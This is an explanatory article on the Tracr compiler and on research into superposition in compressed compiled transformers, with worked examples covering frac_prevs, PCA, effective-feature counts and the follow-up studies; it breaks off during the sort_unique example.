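# Superposition in compressed Tracr transformers

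## How a program becomes a transformer with known features

Tracr is a compiler that turns short, human-readable programs into the weights of a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's large language models. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced it in *Tracr* (2023) as a tool for controlled experiments in interpretability, the field that tries to explain what happens inside trained networks. They first posted the paper in January and presented it as a spotlight later that year at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. The paper also reports two experiments that compressed compiled models into fewer dimensions to study superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions.

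Tracr compiles a program into a transformer that runs it, so researchers can check an explanation of the network against the program. They can't check explanations of a trained network this way, because nobody writes down the algorithm it learns. An explanation may fit every example tried and still be wrong about the mechanism. Researchers can also test interpretability tools on circuits (the components that together carry out some computation) that people have already worked out by hand. But working out circuits by hand takes a lot of labour, and Lindner and colleagues point out that the resulting accounts can be incomplete.

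### Directions in the residual stream

A transformer splits its input into tokens (words, parts of words or single characters) and keeps one vector of numbers for each token position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream, and Tracr's design follows that description. Every layer reads from the stream by a linear projection and adds its result back. What a layer adds stays available to all later layers unless one of them cancels it by adding the negative, so the stream's dimensions work rather like memory.

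A transformer alternates attention layers with multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers. An attention layer moves information between positions. Each of its heads compares a query from one position with a key from every position, uses the softmax function to turn the scores into weights that sum to 1, and adds a weighted average of values to the residual stream. The matrix W_QK determines which positions a head reads from, and W_OV determines what information it moves. An MLP layer works on each position separately and can apply a nonlinear function to the information there.

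A feature is one variable, or one value of a variable, that the model represents as a direction in the residual stream. If all the directions are orthogonal, a layer can read one feature without picking up any of the others, but a space of d dimensions has room for only d orthogonal directions. Superposition represents more than d features by using directions that are not orthogonal. This causes interference, which means that reading one feature also picks up some of the others.

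In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) studied when representing more features than there are dimensions is worth the resulting interference. Their model maps a vector x of n features to a shorter vector h = Mx, then approximates x as x′ = ReLU(MᵀMx + b). M is a learned matrix, b is a learned offset, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each feature is zero with probability S and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Training minimises the squared error, with more weight on the more important features. The off-diagonal entries of MᵀM measure how much one feature leaks into another.

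An example with two features in one dimension shows how this can work. If M = [1, −1] and b = 0, the features point in opposite directions along a line. When only the first is on, at value 1, h = 1 and MᵀMx = (1, −1). The ReLU replaces the −1 with 0, so the output is (1, 0), which matches the input. The second feature alone is also recovered exactly. When both are on at value 1, h is 0 and the output is (0, 0), so both features are lost. The arrangement therefore fails only when both features are on, which happens for one input in 400 if each is independently on 5% of the time.

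Superposition requires both the nonlinearity and sparse features. Without the nonlinearity, the leaked −1 would stay in the output, and Elhage and colleagues show that a purely linear model never performs better by storing more features than it has dimensions. When features were active all the time, the trained toy models represented the most important ones in orthogonal directions and dropped the rest. When five equally important features were each active 5% of the time, training arranged them as a regular pentagon in two dimensions. Superposition works especially well for features that never occur together, and the toy models tended to put such features in shared dimensions, often in opposite directions.

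All of this happened in very small networks that only reproduced their input. According to the Tracr paper, researchers had until then studied superposition only in networks of at most two layers running very simple algorithms. A compiled model could have more layers and perform a multi-step computation, and its features would be known just as well as the toy model's.

### RASP, a programming language for transformers

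Tracr compiles programs written in RASP, the Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language, which Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav introduced in *Thinking Like Transformers* (2021). A RASP program works on whole sequences. It starts from `tokens`, the input itself, and `indices`, the positions 0, 1, 2 and so on. Each further variable is a sequence of the same length.

Elementwise operations, which correspond to MLP layers, compute each entry of a new sequence from the entries at the same position. On a five-letter word, `3*indices` gives 0, 3, 6, 9, 12. A program needs `select` and `aggregate` to move information between positions, and together they correspond to an attention head. `select` takes a sequence of keys, a sequence of queries and a yes-or-no condition, and produces a square table that marks which keys satisfy the condition for each query. For each row of the table, `aggregate` averages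 the entries of another sequence at the marked positions.

Weiss and colleagues give an example with keys 0, 1, 2, queries 1, 2, 3 and the condition "less than". The first row of the table marks one key, the second marks two and the third marks all three. Aggregating the values 10, 20, 30 over this table gives their running average: 10, 15, 20. If a row marks no keys, its output is a default value such as 0.

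RASP has no loops that depend on the input, because a transformer cannot repeat its layers at will. (*ALTA*, by Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, describes a later compiler that can express loops.) Weiss and colleagues used their language to predict how many layers and heads a task requires, and then trained transformers of that size. Tracr produces the weights directly from a program, which was beyond the scope of their work.

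### Six steps from program to weights

The running example in the Tracr paper is a program called `frac_prevs`. At every position it computes the fraction of tokens so far, the current one included, that are "x":

```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

Tracr compiles it as follows.

1. It traces the program into a graph of dependencies. `is_x` depends on `tokens`, the selector `prevs` depends on `indices`, and `frac_prevs` depends on both `is_x` and `prevs`.
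2. It works out which values each variable can take, which is possible because the vocabulary and the maximum length are finite. With a vocabulary of "x" and "y" and three positions, `is_x` can be 0 or 1, and `frac_prevs` can be 0, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3 or 1. The resulting list never misses a value, though it sometimes includes one that does not occur in practice.
3. It translates each operation, independently of the others, into an MLP block or an attention block. The selector supplies W_QK and the aggregation supplies W_OV. An MLP block from one categorical variable to another is simply a lookup table.
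4. It assigns the blocks to layers, so that every block comes after whatever it depends on. The method is a heuristic based on the longest path from the input to each operation. The order is always correct, but the model is not always as small as it could be.
5. It constructs the residual stream by giving every variable a set of dimensions of its own, and stacks the blocks into a full model.
6. It writes out the weight matrices of a standard decoder-only transformer, with a depth and width that fit.

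Compilation involves no training. According to DeepMind's documentation for the code, the compiler computes the MLP weights directly. Until the last step, it works in an intermediate language called Craft, in which every dimension has a label. These labels identify the features of the finished model.

Step five matters most for superposition. Tracr gives each variable a subspace orthogonal to all the others and reserves it in every layer, even if only one layer uses it. Because step three compiles each block independently, Tracr needs a guarantee that no block will disturb a value another block uses, and separate subspaces provide it. A block that reads `is_x` picks up nothing else, and because layers only add to the stream, a value from an early layer is still intact at the end. To reuse dimensions, the compiler would have to track when each variable is no longer needed and add components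 to erase the old values. Keeping the subspaces separate takes more dimensions, but makes interference in the compiled stream zero by construction.

A variable's encoding, which the programmer has to declare, determines how many dimensions it needs. A categorical variable, the default, gets one dimension per possible value, with a 1 in the dimension for the current value and 0 in the others (a one-hot vector). A numerical variable gets a single dimension and stores its value as a magnitude. Tracr's attention heads accept only categorical variables as keys and queries. Averages need numerical variables, because averaging the one-hot vectors for 0 and 1 gives a vector with 1/2 in each of those two dimensions, not the one-hot vector for 1/2.

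Tracr also requires a beginning-of-sequence token, `bos`. A RASP selector may select no positions for a given query, but an attention head's softmax weights always sum to 1, so Tracr's heads attend to `bos` when nothing is selected. In these heads, a selected position scores 1, `bos` scores 1/2 and an unselected position scores 0. The compiler multiplies these scores by 100 before the softmax, and the resulting gap of 50 gives `bos` practically no weight if any position is selected and practically all of it otherwise.

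The compiled transformer has no layer normalisation, which in ordinary transformers rescales the stream before a layer reads it. Rescaling would make the magnitude a layer reads for a numerical variable depend on everything else in the stream at that position. Tracr also does not support combining selectors with "and" and "or", which RASP allows, because an attention head has no natural counterpart for this. Lindner and colleagues still compiled programs for every task in the original RASP paper, including sorting and checking balanced parentheses, though they rewrote a few of the programs first.

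### Running frac_prevs on x, a, c, x

The compiled `frac_prevs` model has a residual stream of 14 dimensions, and 12 of them hold the input embeddings:

- six for the token: `tokens:a`, `tokens:b`, `tokens:c`, `tokens:x`, `tokens:bos` and `tokens:pad`;
- five for the position: `indices:0` to `indices:4`;
- one constant, called `one`, which is always 1. MLP layers use it to add a bias, and attention heads use it to produce the fixed score for `bos`.

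The two remaining dimensions, `is_x` and `frac_prevs`, are numerical and start at zero.

With `bos` in front, the input is bos, x, a, c, x. The embedding fills in the input dimensions. The position of "a", for example, has a 1 in `tokens:a`, in `indices:1` and in `one`. (Positions are counted from 0, starting after `bos`.) The architecture always begins with attention, but this program has to begin with an elementwise operation, so Tracr makes the first attention layer one that does nothing.

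The first MLP layer then computes `is_x`, writing a 1 at both positions that hold an "x". The second attention layer carries out the last two lines of the program. Each position attends equally to itself and to all earlier positions except `bos`, averages their `is_x` values, and writes the result into the `frac_prevs` dimension.

| Token | Index | `is_x` | Values averaged | `frac_prevs` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
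| x | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| a | 1 | 0 | 1, 0 | 1/2 |
| c | 2 | 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1/3 |
| x | 3 | 1 | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 1/2 |

The second MLP layer is empty again, and the model reads its output, 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, from the `frac_prevs` dimension.

### Fourteen dimensions for two computed variables

This layout is easy to follow, but it uses many dimensions to store little information. At any position, at most one of the six token dimensions and at most one of the five index dimensions are in use. After the first MLP layer computes `is_x`, no later layer needs the distinction between "a" and "c", but the residual stream keeps it to the end. The `frac_prevs` dimension is empty until the second attention layer.

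Trained transformers seem to be under the opposite pressure. Elhage and colleagues estimated in 2021 that the layers before the midpoint of a 50-layer transformer typically contain 100 times as many MLP neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. All of these neurons have to pass on their results through the stream, so they expected it to hold its contents in superposition.

Each feature in a compiled model also lies exactly along one coordinate axis, which is unusual. A trained transformer would behave the same if its whole residual stream were rotated and its weights adjusted to match, so there is no particular reason for its features to line up with the axes. An interpretability tool could therefore do well on a compiled model just by inspecting one coordinate at a time, and Lindner and colleagues warn against evaluations that a tool can exploit in this way. Rotating the compiled stream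 would remove this alignment, but each feature would still have its own direction, orthogonal to the others. To make the features share limited space, the researchers added a step after compilation, in which a single learned matrix W maps the stream's D dimensions to a smaller number d.

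## How a learned projection packs the features into fewer dimensions

The compression changes only the residual stream and keeps the MLP weights, W_QK and W_OV frozen at their compiled values. All layers share one learned matrix W with d rows and D columns, and each column gives the direction of one labelled dimension in the smaller stream. When a layer writes a result y with D entries, the compressed model adds Wy to the stream. When a layer reads the stream h, it receives Wᵀh, which again has D entries. Compressing `frac_prevs` from 14 dimensions to 6 therefore means training only the 6 × 14 = 84 entries of W.

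Elhage and colleagues suggested viewing a trained network as a noisy version of a larger one in which every feature has its own dimension. That larger network is usually hypothetical, but here it is the compiled model. Lindner and colleagues describe W as a learned projection from the compiled model to the smaller one.

### What a layer reads

Every contribution to the stream passes through W, and W is linear. So where the compiled stream would hold x, the compressed stream holds Wx, and the next layer reads WᵀWx. If wᵢ is column i of W, entry i of what the layer reads is

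‖wᵢ‖² xᵢ + Σ_{j≠i} (wᵢ · wⱼ) xⱼ

The first term is the feature's own value, scaled by the squared length of its direction. The second is the interference, which *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls cross-talk.

The D × D matrix WᵀW contains all of these coefficients. A diagonal entry near 1 means the model keeps the feature at full strength, and one near 0 means it drops the feature. The off-diagonal entries are the dot products between different directions. Lindner and colleagues label this matrix WᵀW in their plot, but their text gives the shape of W as D × d, which would make it WWᵀ.

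A compressed model behaves exactly like the compiled model with this table inserted before every layer and before the output. If d equalled D, W could be a rotation, which would make the table the identity matrix and eliminate interference. But a table built from d-dimensional directions has rank at most d, so it can't be the identity when d is smaller than D. The question is which departures from the identity do the least harm.

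Because the model writes and reads with the same matrix, the table is symmetric, so if `tokens:x` leaks into `is_x`, then `is_x` leaks into `tokens:x` by the same coefficient. Lindner and colleagues mention using a separate matrix for reading, which would remove this restriction, as well as using a different projection at each layer and changing weights other than W. These changes would make the compressed model more flexible and perhaps more realistic, but training could then move it further from the compiled program.

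No nonlinearity follows the reading step. In the toy models, a ReLU removed negative interference from the output. In a compressed Tracr model, only the frozen layers can filter interference, through the ReLUs in the MLPs and the softmax in the attention heads. (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, added a ReLU to the reading step when they measured superposition in compressed Tracr models.)

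### The two losses

Training minimises the average of L_out + L_layer over the inputs. L_out measures the difference between the final outputs of the compressed and compiled models, using mean squared error for numerical outputs and cross-entropy for categorical ones. L_layer is the sum, over all layers, of the squared differences between the two models' outputs at each layer.

On the input x, a, c, x, L_out is zero for `frac_prevs` if the model outputs 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, regardless of how it computes them. L_layer also penalizes the model unless the first MLP layer outputs 1, 0, 0, 1 for `is_x`, the second attention layer outputs the fractions, and the two empty layers output nothing. Together with the frozen weights, this pushes the compressed model to follow the original steps but doesn't guarantee that it will. A sorting program reached nearly perfect accuracy even though its layer outputs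 differed considerably from the original model's. Lindner and colleagues gave the two losses equal weight and found that other weightings led to similar results.

Under these losses, the program determines how important each feature is. The loss in the toy models rewarded reconstructing every feature according to an importance that the researchers had assigned, whereas these losses do not reward storing a feature for its own sake. In `frac_prevs`, the layers write only `is_x` and `frac_prevs`, so an input feature such as `tokens:a` matters only if a layer needs it to compute one of them.

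Lindner and colleagues trained W for 300,000 steps on batches of 256 inputs, which took between one and four hours on two CPU cores. The learning rate fell linearly from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁶ over the first half of training. They used AdamW, a common variant of gradient descent that also shrinks every weight slightly at each step (weight decay). With their decay factor of 0.1, a direction that received no gradient would end at less than a thousandth of its initial length, so weight decay alone would remove any feature that does nothing to reduce the loss.

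### `frac_prevs` in six dimensions

The compiled `frac_prevs` model has 14 dimensions, but a compressed model with d = 6 computes the fractions essentially as well. With fewer than 6 dimensions, the loss rises.

Lindner and colleagues plot WᵀW for a model with d = 8, two more than the task seems to need, to see how W arranges the features. Like the toy models, the compressed model drops some features, gives some their own dimensions and stores some in overlapping directions.

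| Features | Role in the program | Result at d = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| `tokens:x`, `is_x`, `frac_prevs` | carry the computation from input to output | mostly separate dimensions |
| `tokens:a`, `tokens:b`, `tokens:c` | none | dropped |
| `indices:0` to `indices:4` | determine which positions to average | overlapping directions |

The model can drop "a", "b" and "c" because the first MLP layer only has to detect "x". In the program, `is_x` starts at 0 and should stay at 0 for the other three tokens. If the small stream contains no trace of an "a", the layer writes nothing, which leaves `is_x` at the correct value.

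The compressed transformer can't drop the position features altogether, because its second attention layer uses them to work out which positions come earlier. But only one of the five is on at any position, and the toy models also tended to put such features in shared dimensions. Lindner and colleagues therefore conclude that the compressed transformer confirms the earlier findings in a new setting. Their evidence is a visual reading of one table, and they themselves qualify their description with "mostly". Still, the pattern matches what each feature is for, which they could check only because every row has a label.

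### Why PCA keeps different features

Principal component analysis (PCA) is the standard method for reducing a dataset's dimensions. It finds the direction along which the data vary most, then the perpendicular direction that accounts for most of the remaining variance, and so on. Lindner and colleagues also compressed the `frac_prevs` stream by keeping its first eight principal components, and plotted the same kind of table. Unlike PCA, the learned W kept the features that the task needs, such as `is_x` and `frac_prevs`, and discarded those it doesn't, such as `tokens:a`.

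PCA selects directions by their variance, regardless of what later layers do with a feature. Suppose that "a", "b", "c" and "x" are equally likely at each of five positions. Then `tokens:a` is 1 a quarter of the time, so its variance is 1/4 × 3/4, or about 0.19. `frac_prevs` averages up to five yes-or-no values, which lowers its variance across the five positions to about 0.09. `tokens:a`, which the program ignores, therefore has about twice the variance of `frac_prevs`, which the program outputs.

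W is linear, like a PCA projection, and in the toy models a purely linear network did essentially what PCA does. W differs from PCA because of its training signal. The gradient for W passes through the frozen layers, with their ReLUs and softmaxes, so it depends on which errors change a layer's output. The loss therefore rises with even a small error in `frac_prevs` but not with a large one in `tokens:a`.

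Variance is a poor guide to a feature's role in other networks too. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that learned to classify two features of its input, one simple and one highly nonlinear. It classified both perfectly on new inputs, but in its last hidden layer the simple feature accounted for over 50% of the variance and the nonlinear one for about 5%. The top principal components showed clear clusters for the simple feature but no clear trace of the nonlinear one, so someone studying the network through PCA could easily miss that it computes the second feature.

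### Two variables with the same information

At d = 8, the directions for `tokens:x` and `is_x` partly overlap, which Lindner and colleagues attribute to the information the two features share. After the first MLP layer, both are 1 where the token is "x" and 0 everywhere else. They differ only before then, because `is_x` is still empty when the first MLP layer reads `tokens:x`.

Such sharing could go as far as putting both features on a single line. In this illustration, which again is not a result from the paper, `tokens:x` has a direction of length 1, and `is_x` has a direction of length 0.618 pointing the same way.

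1. At an "x", the stream starts at 1, and the first MLP layer correctly reads `tokens:x` as 1.
2. The layer writes `is_x` = 1, which adds 0.618 and brings the stream to 1.618.
3. The second attention layer reads `is_x` as 0.618 × 1.618, which is 1.

At any other token, the stream stays at 0 and both features read as 0. At an `x` token, `tokens:x` would now read as 1.618 instead of 1, but no later layer uses it, so the two variables can share one dimension without causing an error.

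The interference in this example is helpful. Less than 0.4 of the final reading comes from `is_x`, and the rest comes from `tokens:x`. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, call this constructive interference and found it in networks that compress lists of the words in a passage of text. For instance, "December" and "Christmas" often occur together, so the networks gave them similar directions, and one word's presence helped to reconstruct the other. The effect was strongest when the compression was severe or when training used weight decay. Weight decay favours it because overlapping directions can be shorter. In the example above, the squared lengths add up to 1.38, while two separate dimensions at full strength would need 2.

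Elhage and colleagues trained toy models on correlated features. The models kept these features orthogonal when they had enough dimensions, placed them close together when they had fewer, and merged them into one when they had fewer still. The features in each group switched on and off together, but their exact values were independent, so merging them lost information. In `frac_prevs`, one variable is computed from the other, so merging them need not lose information. Lindner and colleagues say this is how their result goes beyond earlier work on superposition.

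Some of the reduction from 14 dimensions to 6 may come from features that share dimensions despite carrying different information, as in the toy models. But some of it comes from removing repetition that the compiler introduced and dropping tokens that the program never uses, which makes the reduction harder to interpret.

### Three positions in a plane

The position features carry different information, so their overlap needs another explanation. The following example, which does not come from the Tracr paper, illustrates the overlap in a case small enough to work out by hand. It has three positions, 0, 1 and 2, and leaves out `bos`.

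The three position features can be represented in a plane by unit directions at 120° to each other, so that any two have a dot product of −1/2. Toy models arrange three equally important features in this way. Shi and colleagues show that if only one of the three is on, reading with a ReLU recovers it exactly, because the interference with the other two is negative. Exactly one position feature is always on, but an attention head has no ReLU between reading the stream and computing its scores, so the negative interference remains. The head reads position 0 as (1, −1/2, −1/2), position 1 as (−1/2, 1, −1/2) and position 2 as (−1/2, −1/2, 1).

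The first example is a selector with the condition "equal", which makes each position attend only to itself. The compiled head gives a score of 1 to the matching position and 0 to the others. After compression, the score is the dot product of two of the vectors above. For a match this is 1 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 1.5, and for any other pair it is −1/2 − 1/2 + 1/4 = −0.75. Tracr multiplies the scores by 100, so the gap of 2.25 becomes 225, and the matching position still receives practically all the weight despite considerable interference.

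The selector in `frac_prevs` is "this position or earlier". The compiled head gives every selected position a score of 1, so the softmax weights them equally. After compression, the head scores a key by summing the products of query entry i and key entry j for every pair where j is no later than i. For a query at position 1, this is the same as multiplying the key's three entries by 0, 1/2 and −1/2 and adding the results, which gives the three keys scores of 0, 0.75 and −0.75.

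| Query position | Score for 0 | Score for 1 | Score for 2 | Should average | Attends to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | −0.75 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.75 | −0.75 | 0 and 1 | 1 |
| 2 | −0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | 0, 1 and 2 | 2 |

Every position now attends only to itself, so the head copies `is_x`. On the input x, a, x, it outputs 1, 0, 1 instead of the correct 1, 1/2, 2/3.

The directions and the amount of interference are the same whether a head picks out one position or averages over several. To pick out one position, a head only has to give it the highest score, and multiplying the scores by 100 makes small errors in the others harmless. Averaging requires equal scores, so the same multiplication makes small errors worse. A difference of 0.01 between two scores gives one position 2.7 times the weight of the other.

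The outcome reverses if positions 0 and 1 get perpendicular directions of length 1 and position 2 gets none. With the selector from `frac_prevs`, the scores are 1, 0, 0 for a query at position 0, 1, 1, 0 at position 1, and 0, 0, 0 at position 2. The equal scores make the last position average over all three positions, as it should, so all the fractions are right. (In a full model, the score for `bos` would also have to be well below 0 for that query.) But with the "equal" selector, position 2 also averages over all three positions, when it should attend only to itself.

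The amount and direction of interference that a model can tolerate depend on the computation that uses the features. The trained `frac_prevs` model at d = 8 computes its averages accurately even though its position features overlap, so W must arrange them so that the scores of the selected positions stay almost equal.

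## Whether the compressed models hold more features than dimensions

Superposition requires both overlapping feature directions and more features than dimensions. The overlap in the compressed `frac_prevs` model meets only the first condition, and directions can overlap without meeting the second. For example, two directions at 60° in a plane interfere with each other even though the plane has room for two orthogonal ones.

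Lindner and colleagues treated the overlap as enough and wrote that they had successfully induced superposition. Overlap is still a common criterion. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark for tools that extract features from networks, measures superposition by averaging each feature's largest absolute cosine similarity with any other feature, so an average of zero means no superposition. Bereska and colleagues use a stricter criterion, which requires more effective features than dimensions. In 2025 they compressed their own Tracr models and found that none met it.

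### Counting effective features

Most networks come without labels for their features, so Bereska and colleagues first extract features with a sparse autoencoder (SAE). This is a small network that learns to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a long list. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty proportional to the total activation of the directions. Because activation is costly, the researchers treat it as a budget and calculate each direction's share:

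pᵢ = activation of direction i, summed over all samples / activation of all directions, summed over all samples

The number of effective features is F = e^H, where H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ is the entropy of the shares pᵢ. Dividing F by the number of dimensions N gives ψ = F/N, and Bereska and colleagues use the term "superposition" only if ψ is above 1.

If four directions have equal shares, H is ln 4 and F is 4. If the shares are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, H is about 0.94 and F is about 2.6. In a space of three dimensions, ψ would be 1.33 in the first case and 0.85 in the second. But four directions can't all be orthogonal to each other in three dimensions, whatever their shares, so a model can have ψ below 1 and still have more directions than dimensions. Bereska and colleagues accept this, and give the example of a network that uses 1,000 interpretable features but only 50 effective ones, because most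 are rarely active.

F is best understood as an estimate that gives little weight to rare or weak features. The paper interprets it as the minimum number of neurons that could carry the features without interference, which is too strong if taken literally. If the four features in the example can vary independently, three neurons can't carry them all without loss, even when one feature takes 70% of the activation.

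The measure detects superposition in networks known to have it. Bereska and colleagues trained 100 toy models that squeezed 20 features into 5 dimensions, with sparsity ranging from almost none to almost total. They calculated reference values of ψ directly from the weights, and the values they obtained through SAEs correlated with these at 0.94. The reference values ran from about 1 to 4, so the method can find more features than dimensions.

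### A rough count for `frac_prevs`

Neither study reports ψ for `frac_prevs`, but the compiled model's labels are enough for a rough calculation without an SAE. The calculation ignores `bos` and assumes that "a", "b", "c" and "x" are equally likely at each of five positions. It also assumes that the compressed model drops "a", "b" and "c" and keeps the other features at full strength. This leaves nine active features: `tokens:x`, `is_x`, `frac_prevs`, the five position features and the constant `one`. The first three have an average value of 1/4, each position feature has an average value of 1/5, and `one` is always 1, which gives F ≈ 7.2.

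| How to count | F | ψ at d = 8 | ψ at d = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine separate features | 7.2 | 0.90 | 1.20 |
| `tokens:x` and `is_x` as one feature | 6.3 | 0.79 | 1.05 |

At d = 8, the size for which Lindner and colleagues plotted the directions, the model would have nine features in eight dimensions, but ψ would still be below 1. At d = 6, the smallest size that still works well, ψ would be slightly above 1. That excess almost disappears if `tokens:x` and `is_x` count as one feature, which is reasonable because they carry the same information. It could disappear completely if the trained model weakens some of the position features. So the overlap at d = 8 doesn't establish superposition in the stricter sense, and d = 6 is borderline.

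### Reversal and sorting

Bereska and colleagues compressed two other programs, one that reverses a sequence and one that sorts it. Both take sequences of up to five tokens drawn from five symbols. The reversal example in Lindner and colleagues' documentation calculates `length - indices - 1` at each position and copies the token at that index. The new experiments differed from the original ones in several other ways.

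| | Lindner and colleagues | Bereska and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What a layer reads | WᵀWx | ReLU(WᵀWx) |
| Weights of L_out and L_layer | 1 and 1 | 0.01 and 1 |
| Length of training | 300,000 steps | up to 500 epochs, stopping at 100% accuracy |
| Evidence about features | dot products of labelled directions | activation shares from an SAE |

The added ReLU should make superposition easier, as it does in the toy models. The researchers ran five trials, each with a separately trained W, and took activations only from compressed models that reached perfect accuracy. They trained SAEs with 100 directions on the residual stream after the final layer, which normally still contains the outputs of earlier layers along with the answer.

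The compiled reversal model has 45 dimensions but only about 12 effective features (F), so ψ starts at about 0.3. As compression removes dimensions, F stays near 12 and ψ rises towards 1. For sorting, F settles at about 10. Transformers with matching architectures trained from scratch had the same two values of F, which suggests that these values depend more on the tasks than on the compiler.

As N fell below 12 or 10, F fell in step with it, and ψ never went meaningfully above 1. Accuracy declined and then collapsed. If the models could use superposition, F should have stayed at 12 or 10, and ψ should have passed 1.

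The collapse is the strongest part of this evidence because it doesn't depend on an SAE. The exact counts are less certain because an SAE can split one feature into several directions or merge several into one, and its results change with its dictionary size and penalty strength. Bereska and colleagues therefore recommend using F to compare networks, not as a literal count. They suggest that the counts may be meaningful here because F follows N so closely and performance drops below the boundary.

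Bereska and colleagues also cite this pattern as indirect evidence that their measure works. That makes the argument partly circular, since it uses the same data to support both the measure and the absence of superposition. The compiled models make it possible to avoid this circularity because all 45 dimensions are labeled. Matching the SAE's directions to these labels would show which features it found, merged or missed, but the researchers report only the totals.

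Restricting the SAE measurements to perfectly accurate models may also bias the result. Superposition usually reduces accuracy somewhat, so this restriction would exclude a model that held extra features but made occasional mistakes.

### Are the features too dense?

Bereska and colleagues think the models resist superposition because algorithmic tasks lack the sparsity it requires. They argue that operations on sequences need consistent activation patterns across inputs. Lindner and colleagues had instead described the position features as sparse features that never occur together.

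Prieto and colleagues point out that most research on superposition has used features that are both sparse and uncorrelated. Features in a compiled program have a different structure. If a one-hot variable has five equally likely values, each value is active a fifth of the time, and two are never active together. With five independent features that were each active a fifth of the time, two or more would be active on 26% of inputs. But once layers have written several categorical variables, one value of each is active at every position.

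This makes it costly for different variables to share dimensions, but the values of a single variable can share them cheaply. In fact, five values fit into three dimensions without any error, given the ReLU that Bereska and colleagues added:

1. Give the five values the directions (1, 0, 0), (−1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, −1, 0) and (0, 0, 1).
2. When the first value is active, the dot products with the five directions are 1, −1, 0, 0 and 0.
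3. The ReLU replaces −1 with 0, so the layer reads 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, exactly as in the compiled model.

The other four values work the same way. A second five-valued variable can use three further dimensions, so the two variables don't interfere. Together they have ten equally active features in six dimensions, so F is 10 and ψ is about 1.7. Reversal has variables of this kind, such as the positions and the output tokens. The values of each variable are sparse enough for lossless superposition, so density can't be the whole explanation.

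Perhaps arrangements that hold more features than dimensions exist but training doesn't find them. Linda and Phil, in a July 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, argue that squared error doesn't favor superposition. Take three features in two dimensions, with exactly one active at a time. A network can give two features their own dimensions and drop the third, which causes an error of 1 a third of the time. Or it can arrange all three in a triangle. With the best scaling, its output is then 2/3 for the active feature and −1/3 for each of the others, for a total squared error of 1/9 + 1/9 + 1/9. Both arrangements have an average loss of 1/3, so squared error doesn't favor the triangle. If the loss uses the fourth power of the error instead, the average loss is still 1/3 for dropping a feature but only 1/27 for the triangle.

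Both Tracr studies used a squared-error loss on the layers, but this argument applies better to the original compression than to the later one. It assumes that the network reads its features linearly. With a ReLU after the reading step, the triangle recovers every feature exactly, so squared error favours it. In the original compression the reading step is linear, although the frozen layers after it are not.

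That leaves the training procedure as a possible cause of the collapse in the later study. Training stopped as soon as a model reached 100% accuracy, and the smaller models may have needed more time or a better starting point. Starting W from opposite pairs like those above could test this. If accuracy then stayed perfect below 12 dimensions, the collapse would be a failure of training and not a limit set by the task.

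### Storing features and computing with them

All of these results concern how the residual stream stores features. The layers are frozen at their full width, so every MLP keeps all its neurons and lookup tables. A compressed Tracr model might store 12 features in 8 dimensions, but it would still compute each function with the neurons that the compiler provided.

Computation in superposition is a stronger property, in which a network computes more nonlinear functions than it has neurons. Compressing a Tracr model in this sense would require narrower MLPs with new weights, so training W alone would no longer be enough.

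Low loss alone is poor evidence for this stronger property. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues, 2025) showed this for a toy model by Braun and colleagues, which appeared to compute the ReLU of 100 sparse inputs with only 50 neurons. A network that computes 50 of the functions perfectly and ignores the rest has a loss of 0.0833 per feature, and the trained model had a lower loss.

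The advantage came from an unintended part of the task. The model stored its inputs in random directions that were not quite orthogonal, so the residual stream returned a slightly mixed copy of them. Bhagat and colleagues showed that this was equivalent to training a simple one-layer network on the target ReLU(x) + Mx, where the matrix M mixes the inputs. The 50 neurons could lower the loss by fitting both Mx and the ReLUs. When they set M to zero, the network no longer beat 0.0833 on sparse inputs. When they trained a network with the mixing term and then continued training without it, the advantage disappeared immediately.

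*Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) trains a version of this toy model to minimize the fourth power of the error, and argues that the resulting network does compute in superposition.

If Bereska and colleagues' count is right, compressing the Tracr model from 45 dimensions to 12 only removed 33 dimensions it didn't need. The fact that the smaller model still works can likewise be misread as evidence of superposition.

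### Attempts to repeat the compression

DeepMind open-sourced the compiler, but Lindner and colleagues did not include the code that learns W. Anyone who wants to repeat the compression has to rewrite that code from the description in the paper.

Google DeepMind's own interpretability team tried to train SAEs on compressed Tracr models and ran into a range of difficulties, according to its *Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team* (April 2024). The team came to think that compressing a Tracr model without changing its algorithm may be very difficult.

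*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) describes a 2024 benchmark of 86 RASP programs. The benchmark's creators replaced the linear projection with a training method that makes interventions on the smaller model have the same effects as interventions on the original.

As of December 2026, the experiments by Bereska and colleagues appear to be the only published ones that repeat the compression and measure superposition. Nobody seems to have repeated the `frac_prevs` experiment itself, or measured ψ in a compressed model without the added ReLU.

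## Whether the original program still describes the compressed model

A compressed model can give the right answers without running the program it came from. The frozen weights and the per-layer loss make this less likely, but Lindner and colleagues found a case where the layers of the two models disagree. The program is `sort_unique`, which sorts a list of distinct numbers in four steps:

1. The selector `smaller` marks, for each token, every token that is smaller.
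2. `target_pos` counts these marks. Since positions start from 0, the count is also the position where the token belongs.
3. The selector `sel_sort` marks, for each position, the token that belongs there.
4. `sort` copies the marked token to that position.

(The paper prints `<=` in the first step, which would also count the token itself and shift every position by one.)

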